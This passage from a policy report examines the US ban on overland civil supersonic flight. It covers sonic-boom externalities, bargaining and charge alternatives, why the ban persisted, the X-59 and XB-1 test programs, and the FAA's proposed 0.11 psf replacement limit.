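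That estimate would be too low if the ban also delayed the technology. *Drop the Ban on Supersonic Aircraft*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argues that a ban removes the money and experience that would have produced quieter aircraft. Dourado and Hammond add that business jets would have led to larger aircraft with lower fares, just as early versions of many products have led to cheaper ones. This is possible, and the National Research Council also thought that a quiet small jet could help engineers develop a quiet large one. But supersonic airliners would still have used much more fuel. The Office of Technology Assessment expected future ones to burn 1.5 to 2 times as much per seat-mile as the ordinary jets of 1980.

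The Office of Technology Assessment forecast that 400 advanced supersonic airliners would bring in $50 billion and replace 850 ordinary airliners worth $51 billion. Without supersonic airliners, the airlines would therefore have spent about as much on other aircraft, so not every lost sale should be counted as a cost of the ban. The main loss was to passengers, who spent more hours in the air.

### The people under the flight path

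The costs and benefits of the ban both depend on how many supersonic flights there would otherwise have been, which is unknown. The ban spared people few booms if supersonic airliners were bound to fail, but a great many if hundreds would have crossed the country every day. Critics who say that the ban destroyed a large industry therefore also have to count the booms that industry would have made, unless they think its aircraft would have become quiet.

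The number of people under a single flight is easier to estimate. At Concorde's cruising height, NASA's rule of thumb gives a boom carpet about 52 miles wide, and Maglieri and Plotkin's calculation for an aircraft at 60,000 feet gives about 64 miles. Fifty miles is therefore a reasonable, slightly low estimate of the width for an airliner of this kind.

A flight from New York to Los Angeles covers about 2,450 miles, so the 50-mile-wide strip has an area of 122,500 square miles. At the current average density of the 48 contiguous states, about 110 people per square mile, roughly 13 million people would live in the strip. The aircraft carries about 100 passengers, so there are some 130,000 people on the ground for each passenger.

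The real number would depend on the route, because an airline could choose a path over emptier country. The aircraft would also fly below Mach 1 near both airports. The population was smaller when the FAA wrote the rule, at about 70 people per square mile, which gives 8.6 million people under the same flight. The chairman of American Airlines, C. R. Smith, gave a similar estimate during the debate over the SST. According to Invention & Technology, he said a midnight flight from New York to California would "wake up ten million people en route".

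Not all 13 million would have been seriously disturbed, because the boom weakens toward the edges of the strip and people react to it differently. But if only one person in ten under the New York flight could not learn to live with the booms, 1.3 million people would still have objected to a schedule that served a few hundred passengers a day. The share was higher than one in ten in even the outermost part of the Oklahoma City test area, and the booms in that test were weaker than Concorde's.

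### Could the airlines have paid?

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that the people involved in an externality can sometimes settle the matter by bargaining, without a ban, whichever side the law favors. An airline can buy the consent of residents who have a right to quiet, or residents can pay an airline that has a right to fly faster than sound to stay below Mach 1. When bargaining costs nothing, a supersonic flight takes place in either case only if it is worth more to the passengers than quiet is to the residents.

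A rough calculation shows how much the airline could have offered. The Office of Technology Assessment cites an analysis of what travelers paid for speed when jets competed with propeller aircraft and later when Concorde competed with jets. Business travelers would pay about 2.6 times their hourly income to save an hour, and other travelers about 1.3 times. At Concorde's cruising speed, a coast-to-coast flight takes about two and a half hours less than on a 747. If all 100 passengers are traveling on business and earn $100 an hour, each would pay up to $650 for the time saved. That is $65,000 for the whole aircraft, or half a cent for each of 13 million people.

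At eight flights a day, as in the Oklahoma City test, half a cent per boom comes to about $15 a year for each resident. Many people would accept that, since in the test's main results 73 percent of residents thought they could live with the booms without payment. If the same shares held along the whole route and the airlines paid only the other 27 percent, each could receive about $54 a year, or 15 cents a day. Some would probably agree, but people who said they could never get used to the booms would probably want more.

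These figures favor the airline in some ways, because they ignore the cost of the extra fuel and assume that every passenger is on business. Richer passengers would raise the sum, which doubles to one cent per person if their time is valued at $200 an hour. Scholl says that faster flights also lead people to take trips they would not otherwise take, as jets did for Hawaii, and the calculation leaves out this benefit. The office warned that estimates of this kind are imprecise, but only a very large error would turn half a cent into a sum that people would notice.

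The benefit per person under the flight path is no larger for a business jet. Ten passengers who each earn $1,000 an hour and save two hours would together pay up to $52,000, or 0.4 cents for each person under the path. The boom would be weaker, at about 1 pound per square foot compared with 2 for a large airliner, but nearly as many people would hear it.

In practice the two sides could not have bargained. An airline would have needed millions of contracts, each worth less than it cost to draw up. If every resident had to agree, one person could have blocked the route or held out for a huge payment. If the airline had the right to fly, residents would have had to raise money together to stop the flights, and each would have had a reason to let the others pay. Paying only the people whom the booms seriously disturbed would have been cheaper, but then everyone would have had a reason to claim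 they were seriously disturbed. Coase himself thought that government regulation could work better than bargaining when a harm affects many people.

Compensating people afterward would have been little easier. In Oklahoma City, residents reported far more damage than engineers could find, and the main harm was annoyance. If airlines had paid every claim, they would have paid for a great deal of damage they hadn't caused, but if they had paid only for proven damage, the people they woke up would have received almost nothing.

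The other classic remedy is a charge on activities that harm bystanders, which the economist Arthur Pigou proposed in the 1920s. The government would estimate the harm from each boom and bill the airline for it. Flights worth more than the harm they did would continue, and the rest would stop. Airlines would not need anyone's consent. A charge that rose with the loudness of the boom and the number of people under it would also have encouraged quieter aircraft, emptier routes and daytime flights. The ban gave airlines no such incentives, because it prohibited flights with faint booms over deserts as well as flights with loud booms over Chicago.

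A charge would also have eased the FAA's worry that no one could be sure a particular boom would stay within a limit. The charge could be based on the average boom an aircraft makes at a given weight and altitude, so it would not matter much if some booms were louder than expected.

The right charge would be hard to set. At one cent per person, a New York to Los Angeles flight would owe $130,000, or $1,300 for each of its 100 passengers, which is twice what they would pay for the time saved. At a quarter of a cent it would owe $325 per passenger, and the flight might go ahead. Whether the route is used therefore depends on a difference of less than a cent in the estimated harm. The FAA had found no acceptable level of boom in 1970, and to set a charge it would have needed to know the cost of every level. Passengers would also have more influence on the result than the people below, since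 the value of an hour saved rises with the passenger's income.

Regulators have considered charges for other harms from aircraft. In 2001, the National Research Council reported that the UN's civil aviation agency was studying fees and emissions trading for carbon dioxide. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever an aircraft emits it, so one price can cover every flight. The harm from a sonic boom, however, depends on who is underneath, whether they are asleep, and how loud it is when it reaches them.

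For an aircraft like Concorde, a ban was therefore a reasonable substitute for payment. The passengers' gain was tiny for each person disturbed, and working out the right price would have taken a great deal of effort, probably to reach the same result. The argument fails for flights that disturb nobody. A flight at Mach cutoff sends no boom to the ground, so the right charge would have been zero, but the ban forbade it anyway. At Mach 1.15, near the upper limit for such flights, a coast-to-coast trip would take about an hour less than on an ordinary jet. Even that loss may be small. Boeing was studying an airliner that would fly close to the speed of sound when the National Research Council reported, but dropped the idea the next year because airlines preferred to save fuel.

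## Why did the ban last more than fifty years?

When the FAA issued the ban in 1973, it agreed to lift any restriction that proved unnecessary. In its 2026 proposal, the FAA wrote that it still lacked the data to determine a tolerable level of sonic boom, the same reason it had given in 1970 for not setting a noise limit. In between, researchers had learned much about how booms form and how loud they seem. But nobody had repeated the Oklahoma City test, which exposed a whole city to booms for months, with booms quiet enough that most people might accept them.

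### The missing data

To learn how much quiet booms bother people, researchers have to fly a quiet-boom aircraft over a community many times and survey the residents. A company will pay to develop one only if it expects to sell it, and many buyers would want to fly it over land. The FAA would not allow that without a limit on the boom, and it would not set a limit without survey data on what residents would accept.

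The speed limit made the problem worse because manufacturers gained nothing from a quieter design. NASA commissioned the X-59, an experimental aircraft, to make a quiet boom of about 75 PLdB. That target is some 30 decibels below Dourado's guess for Concorde, and people would hear it as roughly a tenth as loud. Yet the 1973 rule would bar an airliner with the X-59's boom from exceeding Mach 1 over land, just as it barred Concorde.

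A quiet shape also requires compromises. To keep the shocks from merging, the X-59's designers gave it a nose so long that the pilot cannot see ahead through a window and relies on cameras and a screen. An airliner or business jet would need some of the same compromises in length, weight or cabin space. If the rule were a noise limit, a manufacturer that accepted them could sell aircraft allowed to fly supersonically anywhere in the country. Under the ban, it could only hope that the FAA would change the rule after seeing evidence from its quiet aircraft, and a new rule would also help competitors who had not paid for that evidence.

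A company could not easily have collected that evidence anyway. A special flight authorization confines the boom to a test area, and the FAA describes these areas as isolated. A company can measure its boom there with microphones, but it can learn little about what city residents think of the noise.

### Attempts at reform

The FAA did work on rules for supersonic aircraft during these decades. The main steps, mostly from the history in its 2026 proposal, were these:

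| Year | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | The FAA asks for information on supersonic engines, ways to certify their noise, and the trade-offs between noise, performance and cost | Leads to the 1990 proposal |
| 1990 | The FAA proposes to apply ordinary jets' airport noise limits to supersonic aircraft | The FAA withdraws the proposal in 1994, saying it needs more research |
| 1994 | A policy statement says future supersonic airliners must have no greater noise impact on communities than ordinary jets | The FAA updates the statement in 2008 and keeps the principle |
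| 2018 | Congress tells the FAA to lead on supersonic policy, write airport noise rules and modernize the permits | Leads to the next two steps |
| 2020 | The FAA proposes airport noise limits for some supersonic aircraft | No final rule by mid-2026 |
| 2021 | The FAA simplifies applications for special flight authorizations | In force |

None of these steps would have lifted the speed limit. Apart from the permit rule, they mainly concerned the noise of supersonic aircraft around airports, which comes from the engines, not the boom. The FAA needs a standard for that noise before it can certify a new type of aircraft. The 2018 Act came closest to reopening the question of the ban. It required the FAA to review every two years, starting at the end of 2020, whether the available data would let it amend the ban. This set a schedule for the review that the agency had promised in 1973, but nobody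 had collected the data needed to change the rule.

Even the airport noise rules stalled. The FAA's 2020 proposal covered supersonic aircraft weighing up to 150,000 pounds that cruise at up to Mach 1.8. Efficient supersonic engines push out a narrow, fast jet of air, which makes them louder at takeoff than the wide engines on modern airliners, so the FAA proposed looser limits for these aircraft than for new subsonic jets. The European Commission objected that supersonic aircraft must meet the latest subsonic standards and that the proposal would let them compete unfairly.

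The Center for Growth and Opportunity, a research center at Utah State University, supported the proposal. Its comment, *Noise Certification of Supersonic Airplanes*, dismisses this objection as protection for European manufacturers. The Commission's own remark about competition makes that plausible. But the Commission's main demand was close to the FAA's own earlier position. The FAA had told Americans in 1994 and again in 2008 that supersonic airliners would be no noisier around airports than other jets.

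The center's comment makes a better point about investors. The FAA could already certify a supersonic aircraft by writing a noise rule for that model, so the lack of a general standard did not legally block anyone. But investors asked for billions of dollars might not be able to tell a complicated rule from one that threatened their investment, and might put their money elsewhere. This argument is stronger for the speed ban than for airport noise, because the ban did threaten their investment, as a commenter on the original rule had warned.

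After 2020, the FAA stopped pursuing its own airport standard and worked through the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets common standards for civil flying.

The permits meanwhile went almost unused. The FAA issued the first one only in 2003, thirty years after the ban. By mid-2026 it had issued four:

- Scaled Composites received one in 2003 for SpaceShipOne, a rocket-powered spaceplane.
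- Gulfstream received one in 2010 for the G650, a business jet that cruises below Mach 1.
- Boom Supersonic received one in 2024 for the XB-1, a small jet built to test technology for its planned airliner.
- Hermeus received one in 2026 for an unmanned aircraft, the Quarterhorse Mark 2.1.

For the first fifty years, then, nobody used a permit to test a forerunner of a supersonic passenger aircraft. Few companies applied because few had a supersonic aircraft to fly. The paperwork is not a good explanation, since the FAA estimates that an application costs the operator about $111,000, which is trivial next to the cost of building such an aircraft.

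### What engineers built anyway

Missing data and missing incentives only partly explain why the ban lasted. Several groups worked on quiet supersonic aircraft while it was in force, and in most cases the government paid for at least part of the work.

Engineers had worked out around 1970 that the right shape could keep an aircraft's shocks from merging into a full N-wave. In 2003 a program funded by NASA and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, tested this with an F-5 fighter that had a reshaped nose and underside. Microphones on the ground recorded a flattened pressure wave, which showed that the shaping still had an effect after the wave had passed through the real atmosphere. A few years later Gulfstream and NASA flew an F-15 fighter with a long telescoping spike on its nose, which split the front shock into several weaker ones. Gulfstream's work shows that a private company would invest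 something in quieter booms without any legal reward, but the company did not build a supersonic jet afterward.

NASA also found a way to survey communities without a quiet aircraft. In 2018 its pilots flew F/A-18 fighters in a special dive off Galveston, Texas, which put the loud boom out at sea and a soft thump over the city. NASA recruited about 500 residents to report what they heard. But each dive produced a thump over only a small area, and it could not imitate an airliner passing overhead several times a day for months. These flights did not give the FAA the level it was looking for.

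Aerion, an American company, spent almost two decades designing a supersonic business jet. Its AS2 would have flown at up to Mach 1.4 over water and just below Mach 1 over land, with the option of Mach cutoff if the FAA ever allowed it. Aerion did not design the jet around a quiet boom, which was a sensible response to a speed limit because a quieter boom would have added costs without earning the right to fly supersonically over land.

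Aerion closed in May 2021, saying it could not raise the money to begin production, although it had reported orders worth more than $11 billion. The ban may have contributed by making the jet less useful and investors more nervous. But it had not removed all demand, since customers had ordered a jet that would have had to stay below Mach 1 over the United States. Developing a new aircraft and engine costs billions of dollars before the first delivery, which would have been a problem for Aerion even if a noise limit had replaced the ban.

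### The X-59 and the XB-1

The X-59 is the most direct attempt to fill the gap in the data. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Management of the Low-Boom Flight Demonstrator Project* (2020), an audit of the program, traces it to feasibility studies that began in 2012. NASA expected several companies to bid for the contract to build the aircraft, but only Lockheed Martin did, and it won the contract in March 2018. The agency committed to a cost of $583 million, including a reserve of $134 million, to build the aircraft and check its noise. The plan had three phases:

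| Phase | Purpose | Planned flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Build the aircraft and gradually clear it to fly faster and higher | 30 to 50 |
| 2 | Measure the boom and check that it is as quiet as predicted | About 60 |
| 3 | Fly over communities across the country and survey the residents | About 300 |

NASA planned to finish the second phase by October 2023 and give regulators the survey results in time for an ICAO committee meeting in 2025. In 2020 the inspector general warned that delays threatened that date. The X-59 did not fly until 28 October 2025. Its first flight lasted 67 minutes and reached 230 miles per hour, according to AIN's *X-59 Heads to Florida as NASA Marks One-year First-flight Anniversary* (2026).

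Progress was faster in 2026. The X-59 first flew above Mach 1 on 5 June, according to *NASA's X-59 Aircraft Flies Supersonic for First Time* (Hatfield, 2026). A week later it reached Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet, the speed and altitude for which NASA designed its quiet boom (Aviation Week, *NASA X-59 Flies At Mach 1.4 ‘Mission Conditions’*, 2026). By late October it had made 41 flights and reached Mach 1.53. *NASA Takes Ownership of X-59 Supersonic Aircraft* (Ryan, 2026) reports that NASA took ownership from Lockheed Martin on 18 November and planned next to measure the boom over California, before flying the aircraft over any communities.

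The program was therefore at the end of its first phase, with roughly 360 flights left under the 2020 plan. At the first year's pace, they would take almost nine years. Test aircraft usually fly more often once engineers have cleared them for routine use, but even at three times the first year's pace, the surveys would last until about the end of 2029.

Boom Supersonic took a cheaper and quicker path. Its XB-1 carries one pilot and is about a third the size of the airliner the company wants to build. It first exceeded Mach 1 over the California desert on 28 January 2025 and did so again on 10 February. According to the FAA, the February flight demonstrated Mach cutoff. Boom paid for the aircraft with investors' money. It did not need to know how much noise residents would tolerate, because it proposed to fly so that no boom reached them.

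Private and public money went to different problems. Investors paid for a demonstration that would help one company sell its airliner, while the government paid for information about people's reactions, which no manufacturer can keep to itself. NASA will give the survey results to foreign regulators as well as to the FAA. A company that spent half a billion dollars on such surveys would have been subsidizing its competitors. The government would therefore probably have had to pay for much of the research even without the ban. The ban also removed the ordinary commercial reasons for building the aircraft that the research required.

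### Demand, ICAO and politics

The ban covered boom-free flights at Mach cutoff, which the FAA had known about since 1970. The agency had the data to write a rule for these flights many years before it proposed one in 2026. The proposal relied on measurements from a 1980 government study of Concorde's secondary booms in New England and from NASA test flights in 2012. The FAA did have practical worries, because a crew flying at Mach cutoff needs good forecasts of wind and temperature along the whole route, and these have improved a great deal since 1973. But the agency does not seem to have tried to write such a rule until a company showed that it had a use for one.

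The simplest explanation is weak demand. Until recently, few companies both wanted to fly faster than sound over the United States and had an aircraft that could do it. The industry is still small. In 2026 the FAA counts only two manufacturers developing supersonic passenger aircraft, and it expects five operators to seek permission to fly under its new rule in the first five years. It estimates that replacing the permits would save these operators and the agency $2.4 million in paperwork costs over that period.

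Weak demand and the missing data are hard to separate as explanations, because a ban on the most valuable routes also reduces demand. Weak demand seems to be the better explanation for roughly the first 25 years, when the ban itself did little economic harm. The missing data matter more after about 2000, once a supersonic business jet had become plausible and the 2003 flights had shown that shaping worked. A clear noise limit at that point would have given Gulfstream or Aerion a target, though neither would have been certain to reach it.

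ICAO's slow work explains less than it appears to, because the United States wrote its ban without ICAO and could have changed it without ICAO. The FAA gave the international process priority over its own airport noise rule only after 2020. Countries do have good reasons to wait for a common rule, since an airliner that can fly supersonic over only one country is worth less to airlines. ICAO's environmental committee endorsed an airport noise standard for supersonic aircraft in February 2025, and ICAO expects to finish a standard for the boom in 2031. But ICAO was also waiting for the same evidence as the FAA. The committee meets every three years, and NASA had hoped to present its surveys two meetings before the one in 2031.

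The politics also favored keeping the ban. Passengers had never been able to fly from New York to Los Angeles in half the time, so they did not miss it. The millions of people the rule protected heard no booms from airliners, so they had no reason to think about it. Neither group had much reason to organize, and a federal regulation with no expiry date stays in force until someone changes it. Manufacturers did have a reason to seek a change. Juan Alonso, a professor of aeronautics at Stanford University, said in BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026) that NASA and American industry had been pushing for one "for a very long time". For most of that time, though, they had no privately built supersonic aircraft to support their case.

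The government moved quickly after the XB-1's test flights. Less than four months after the last supersonic one, President Trump signed an executive order telling the FAA to repeal the ban. That August the agency held eight listening sessions, all with manufacturers and trade associations, and on 30 June 2026 it announced its proposal. *FAA Takes First Steps to Repeal Supersonic Flight Ban* (Daleo, 2026) describes significant pressure from both Congress and the White House. The order set a deadline of 6 June 2027 for final noise standards, which is probably years before NASA can finish its surveys and about four years before ICAO expects its own standard.

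The FAA could meet this demand without knowing how much noise residents would accept because it proposed a limit so low that, in its view, no recognizable boom would remain. It expects the first operators to comply by using Mach cutoff. Aircraft that make a soft but audible thump would still need a permit to exceed Mach 1 over land, because the agency wants more research before it allows that sound.

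## What would replace the ban, and does the new limit measure the right thing?

On 6 June 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14304, *Leading the World in Supersonic Flight*. The order directed the FAA to repeal the overland ban by 3 December 2025, according to *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The agency published its proposal on 2 July 2026, seven months after that deadline.

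The order requires the FAA to first replace the speed limit with an interim noise standard, then write a final standard that covers both the boom and the noise around airports. The final standard must be based on test data, take account of what communities will accept, and include a process for periodic review. Because these requirements apply only to the second stage, the order does not require the FAA to find out what people will tolerate before lifting the ban. The July proposal carries out only the first stage.

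### The three conditions

Under the FAA's proposal, an operator could fly a civil aircraft faster than Mach 1 over the United States on three conditions:

- The boom's overpressure at the surface must not exceed 0.11 psf.
- The FAA must first find that the operator has shown it can stay within that limit.
- The operator must follow any conditions the FAA attaches to keep its flights within the limit.

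The limit applies separately to the primary boom and to secondary booms, which bend back down from the upper atmosphere. The finding would last as long as the operator met the criteria behind it, and the operator would not need approval for each flight or route. The FAA does not intend its conditions to determine where an aircraft may fly. It estimates that the paperwork would cost an operator $19,257 once for each aircraft type, compared with about $111,000 a year for special flight authorizations. Those authorizations would remain available for test flights that send a boom to the ground.

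The proposed wording needs some repair. Paragraph (b) begins "Notwithstanding paragraph (a)" and then bars any flight above Mach 1 without a special flight authorization. Taken literally, that would cancel the new permission in paragraph (a), but the FAA's explanation makes clear that the agency means the authorization as an alternative to it.

An operator would have to satisfy the FAA on two things, which the agency calls the method of compliance and the means of compliance. The method is how the operator demonstrates that the aircraft can stay within 0.11 psf. At first, operators would mostly do this by flying over microphones, and later they could use computer models validated by flight tests. The means is how the operator keeps the boom within the limit on ordinary flights, when there may be no microphones below. It might be software that calculates a safe speed from the weather along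 the route, or instructions from a dispatch center.

The FAA prescribes the noise test for ordinary jets in detail. Under the new rule, it would let each operator propose a test and judge the proposal by five factors, such as whether physical measurements support it and whether the operator has documented its assumptions. These factors are in the explanation of the rule but not in the rule itself, and a draft circular describing one acceptable test is only guidance. The new rule, like the 1973 rule, would therefore lack the standard for measuring booms that Congress required in 1968.

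The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank that supports the proposal, wants the five factors written into the regulation rather than left to guidance, which the FAA can change without asking for public comment. The request is sensible because the factors would determine who may fly.

The institute also wants the FAA to review only the method, an option the agency had asked for comments on. It argues that an operator cannot control the atmosphere, so the FAA should examine how well the operator predicts and manages it. But in the FAA's terms, predicting and managing the atmosphere on each flight is the means of compliance, not the method. If the agency reviewed only the method, it would know that an aircraft had once passed quietly over a set of microphones, but little about how the airline planned to do the same in different weather the following week.

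### How fast could an aircraft fly?

The FAA expects the first operators to comply by using Mach cutoff. The speed this allows depends on the speed of sound, which is about 295 meters per second in the cold air at cruising altitude and about 340 meters per second in the warmer air at the surface.

The shocks from an aircraft in steady flight move over the ground at the aircraft's speed, and they can descend only through air in which sound travels more slowly than that. Sound travels faster in the warmer air lower down, so the shocks' path flattens as they descend. At the height where the speed of sound equals the aircraft's speed, they travel horizontally and then bend back up. This happens above the ground if the aircraft is flying at less than 340 meters per second, the speed of sound at ground level. At cruising altitude, sound travels at about 295 meters per second, so in still air at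 standard temperatures the shocks stay above the ground up to about Mach 1.15.

The distance from New York to Los Angeles is about 3,950 kilometers. Ignoring wind, climb and descent, the cruise would take:

| Cruise speed | Speed in meters per second | Time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mach 0.85 (ordinary jet) | 251 | 4.4 hours | |
| Mach 1.15 (Mach cutoff) | 339 | 3.2 hours | 1.1 hours |
| Mach 1.7 | 502 | 2.2 hours | 2.2 hours |

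Boom Supersonic is developing an airliner, Overture, that it plans to fly at a cruising speed of Mach 1.7, according to Avi-Go's *FAA Proposed Supersonic Overland Rule Draws Technical Criticism Over Sonic-Boom Standard*. Crossing the country at Mach cutoff would save passengers about half as much time as crossing it at Mach 1.7.

Wind changes the Mach number an aircraft can reach before its boom touches the ground, but not the ground speed it can reach. Suppose the air at the surface is calm and the wind at cruising height blows from the west at 30 meters per second, about 67 miles per hour. The aircraft can then reach Mach 1.25 flying west but only Mach 1.05 flying east, and in both directions it covers about 340 meters of ground each second. A headwind slows an ordinary jet and a tailwind speeds it up, so the supersonic aircraft would beat it by about an hour and three-quarters going west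 but by only about 40 minutes going east.

FLYING's *ICAO Adopts Stricter CO2, Noise Standards for New Aircraft* reports Boom's claim that Overture will cruise at about Mach 1.3 over land. At standard temperatures, an aircraft could do that without its sonic boom reaching the ground only against a headwind of nearly 100 miles per hour, so it would arrive no sooner than an aircraft flying at Mach 1.15 in still air.

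Cold weather lowers the highest qualifying speed. When the surface air is at minus 10 degrees Celsius, sound travels there at about 325 meters per second, and the highest qualifying speed falls to about Mach 1.10. High ground has a similar effect because the air over it is usually colder. Operators would also have to fly somewhat slower than the theoretical maximum, because no forecast of wind and temperature along a whole route is exact. In NASA's tests of Mach cutoff, researchers measured the atmosphere in the area where the aircraft was about to fly. An airline would need equally good information for a route thousands of kilometers long. Avi-Go reports that the Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, questions whether a crew could maintain the cutoff condition for an entire commercial flight.

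The pilots question how useful the rule would be more than whether it would protect anyone. A crew unsure of staying below the limit could slow to an ordinary jet's speed. The more often crews had to do this, the less reason there would be to buy the aircraft.

Operators have few other ways to comply. Concorde's boom was 1.94 psf, nearly 18 times the proposed limit. Since overpressure falls with the three-quarters power of distance, Concorde would have had to fly about 46 times higher to meet the limit, or some 450 miles up, which is too high for any aircraft to fly. Designers could instead shape an aircraft so that its shocks never merge. The FAA would accept that in principle, but the boom would still have to stay below 0.11 psf. For now the proposal would open a narrow band of speeds just above Mach 1, and civil aircraft would still be barred from flying over the country at Concorde's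 speeds.

### Where the number came from

The FAA took the 0.11 psf limit from two sets of measurements. One came from Farfield Investigation of No-boom Thresholds (FaINT), the NASA flight project that the FAA cites as its main evidence for Mach cutoff. NASA flew an aircraft within a narrow range of speeds and altitudes in normal weather and measured what reached the ground. When the cutoff worked, the boom was gone and only evanescent waves remained. These are faint pressure disturbances that fade with distance as they leak below the height where the shocks turn back. NASA described them as a low rumble about as loud as background street noise.

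The other set came from a 1980 study of Concorde by a research center in the Department of Transportation. The center's engineers recorded small pressure changes with microphones and vibration sensors in New England. They used airline schedules and FAA radar tracks to match these changes, which were secondary booms, to Concorde flights offshore.

The FAA looked for a pressure that would separate successful cutoff flights from the rest, and concluded that at or below 0.11 psf only evanescent waves and "unheard" secondary booms remained. It chose this approach because it still lacked data on what people would tolerate. The limit is therefore based on the agency's judgment of when a boom had weakened enough, rather than on a survey of people who had lived with sounds at that level.

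As in 1973, the FAA looked for a limit below which, in its view, no boom would reach the ground. The new limit tracks the harm much more closely, and it would legalize supersonic flights that send no boom to the ground. But the FAA still has not said what level of boom would be acceptable.

The FAA's notice describes the two data sets but doesn't show how it calculated the 0.11 psf limit from them, so it is hard to check why the limit isn't, for example, 0.08 or 0.2. Avi-Go's *FAA Supersonic Flight Rule Faces Legal Challenge Over Weak Scientific Basis* reports Earthjustice's objection that the 1980 study was meant to show how secondary booms scatter in the atmosphere, not how much people can stand. The study's readings ranged from 0.01 to 0.69 psf, which doesn't by itself explain the choice of 0.11. Avi-Go notes that a federal appeals court recently threw out another Department of Transportation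 order because the department had not reasonably explained its decision. The FAA could reduce the risk of a similar ruling by publishing its reasoning in the final rule.

The proposed text defines a sonic boom and its primary and secondary forms, but it doesn't define overpressure. Engineers usually use the term for the initial rise in pressure. The 1980 study instead recorded the full swing from the highest pressure to the lowest, which is twice the initial rise in a symmetrical N-wave. A boom that just meets the limit when measured by its initial rise could therefore be at double the limit when measured by its full swing.

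### Pressure or loudness?

Several experts object that the proposal limits overpressure, which McCurdy's tests showed to be a poor guide to how loud a boom seems. William Crossley, a professor of aeronautics at Purdue University, told Aerospace America that a "simple pressure level is not sufficient to determine how annoying" the flights will be. He suggested a standard in decibels adjusted to human hearing.

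The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), which studies the environmental effects of transport, made a similar point. It noted that experts working for ICAO had considered about 70 ways of measuring a boom in 2014 and set overpressure aside early, according to *The FAA's Supersonic Overland Rule Draws Fire Over Its Sonic-Boom Metric* (de Vries, 2026). ICAO's *Advancing Global Standards for Aircraft Noise* (2025) reports that six measures were still under study in 2025. De Vries adds that NASA researchers concluded in 2016 that overpressure alone does not adequately describe Mach cutoff. The FAA's source for the FaINT results is a NASA paper from the same year.

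The FAA has known of the alternative for more than half a century. In August 1973, five months after it issued the ban, its research service published a report by Higgins and Carpenter (1973) that outlined when supersonic flights over land might be possible. They based their limits on perceived level, measured in PLdB, and the probability of breaking glass.

Loudness is not easy to turn into a rule either. Loubeau (2022), a NASA acoustics researcher, says a measure for certifying aircraft should be well defined, be easy to use, work in real-world conditions, and predict how people perceive booms outdoors and indoors. Overpressure is easy to use but fails to predict perception. Perceived level does better but misses some of the rattling that bothers people inside buildings, so researchers have devised a separate indoor measure with a correction for low frequencies.

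Nobody had tested any of these measures on the sounds that the FAA's rule would mostly allow. Acoustics Today reported in 2018 that studies of human reactions had not covered secondary booms, the noise beyond the edge of the boom carpet, or the effects of either on sleep. A limit in PLdB would have matched human hearing better, but the FAA would still have had to choose the number without a survey.

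The choice of measure could still matter. By a rough calculation, reducing a boom's pressure from 1.94 to 0.11 psf without changing its shape lowers it by about 25 decibels. If Concorde's boom was about 105 PLdB, as Dourado guesses, the result would be about 80 PLdB, slightly louder than the X-59's target of 75 PLdB. That estimate is probably too high, because real booms that weak usually rise more gradually, which makes them quieter. But the proposed limit doesn't require a gradual rise, so it would allow a sharp crack as well as a dull rumble if both peaked at 0.11 psf.

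The reverse problem is likely to do more harm. A designer can make a boom quieter by making its pressure rise more slowly, without bringing the peak below 0.11 psf. The FAA would forbid that boom even if people barely noticed it, and might allow a weaker but sharper one that they found louder. Designers would then work on lowering peak pressure rather than noise.

Victor Sparrow, a professor of acoustics at Pennsylvania State University, told Aerospace America that the limit will probably protect the public until there are better data, and that covering secondary booms is particularly important. Crossley is right that pressure does not measure annoyance, but Sparrow is probably right that few people will be annoyed while the limit is this low and the first operators use Mach cutoff. The flaw in the measure would matter more if the FAA later raised the limit to allow quiet supersonic aircraft.

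The Competitive Enterprise Institute argues that an overpressure limit is better than a speed ban because it "directly tracks environmental and community impact". The comparison with the speed ban is fair, but McCurdy's results show that the claim about tracking is too strong. The institute's own filing cites a NASA presentation in support of replacing the ban with a noise standard, and notes that NASA states its target for the X-59 in perceived level.

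The institute makes a better argument about uncertainty. Turbulence, wind and temperature alter a boom on its way down, so a manufacturer may be unable to prove that every flight will meet the limit. Airlines might then leave such wide safety margins that few routes would be worth flying. The FAA raised almost the same difficulty in 1973 as a reason not to set a noise limit at all. The institute wants the FAA to collect and share data from flights so that operators can narrow those margins. It also wants the agency to reassess the limit within three years and to consider allowing shaped booms above 0.11 psf if communities have shown they accept them.

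That deadline would fix a weakness that the interim limit shares with the 1973 rule, which set no date for a review. The executive order requires periodic review of the final standard, but not of the interim limit. If the FAA finishes the final standard by June 2027, as the order requires, the interim limit will be short-lived and the omission will matter little. But the agency was seven months late with its first proposal, and it will probably have very little survey data by then.

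Boom has not publicly answered the criticism of the measure in detail. A spokesperson told Aerospace America in July that the company welcomed the draft and would comment after studying it. Scholl said that a revival of supersonic passenger travel was "now inevitable". Other companies may be less happy with the draft, as Avi-Go reports that Aviation Week described the industry's comments in August as "largely negative".

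In the proposal, the FAA mainly defends the rule as a first step. It asks for data that would support a different limit and says it may later regulate evanescent waves if public health requires it. It did not want to wait until 2031 for ICAO's boom standard. A cautious interim limit is a reasonable way to legalize flights that probably bother nobody, but it would be much harder to defend as a permanent standard because it would keep out quiet aircraft for a reason unrelated to how they sound.

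### What the limit leaves out

The proposal does not cover focus booms, the stronger booms that form when an aircraft accelerates or turns. The FAA says they affect a small area for a short time and that crews can manage them by maneuvering gently. This exclusion is unlikely to matter much for the first aircraft, because shocks released while accelerating in level flight below the cutoff speed should also bend upward before they reach the ground. It would matter more for a shaped aircraft that cruised at Mach 1.4 and had to pass through the cutoff speed on every trip. Loubeau (2023) lists focus booms, along with takeoff, climb and cruise, among the conditions a noise certificate has to consider.

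The proposed text is also unclear about focus booms. Its definition of a sonic boom is broad enough to include them, and it limits any sonic boom at the surface to 0.11 psf. The FAA says only in the accompanying explanation that it does not mean to regulate focus booms. Operators would want that exception in the rule itself, as would residents trying to find out whether a loud boom was legal.

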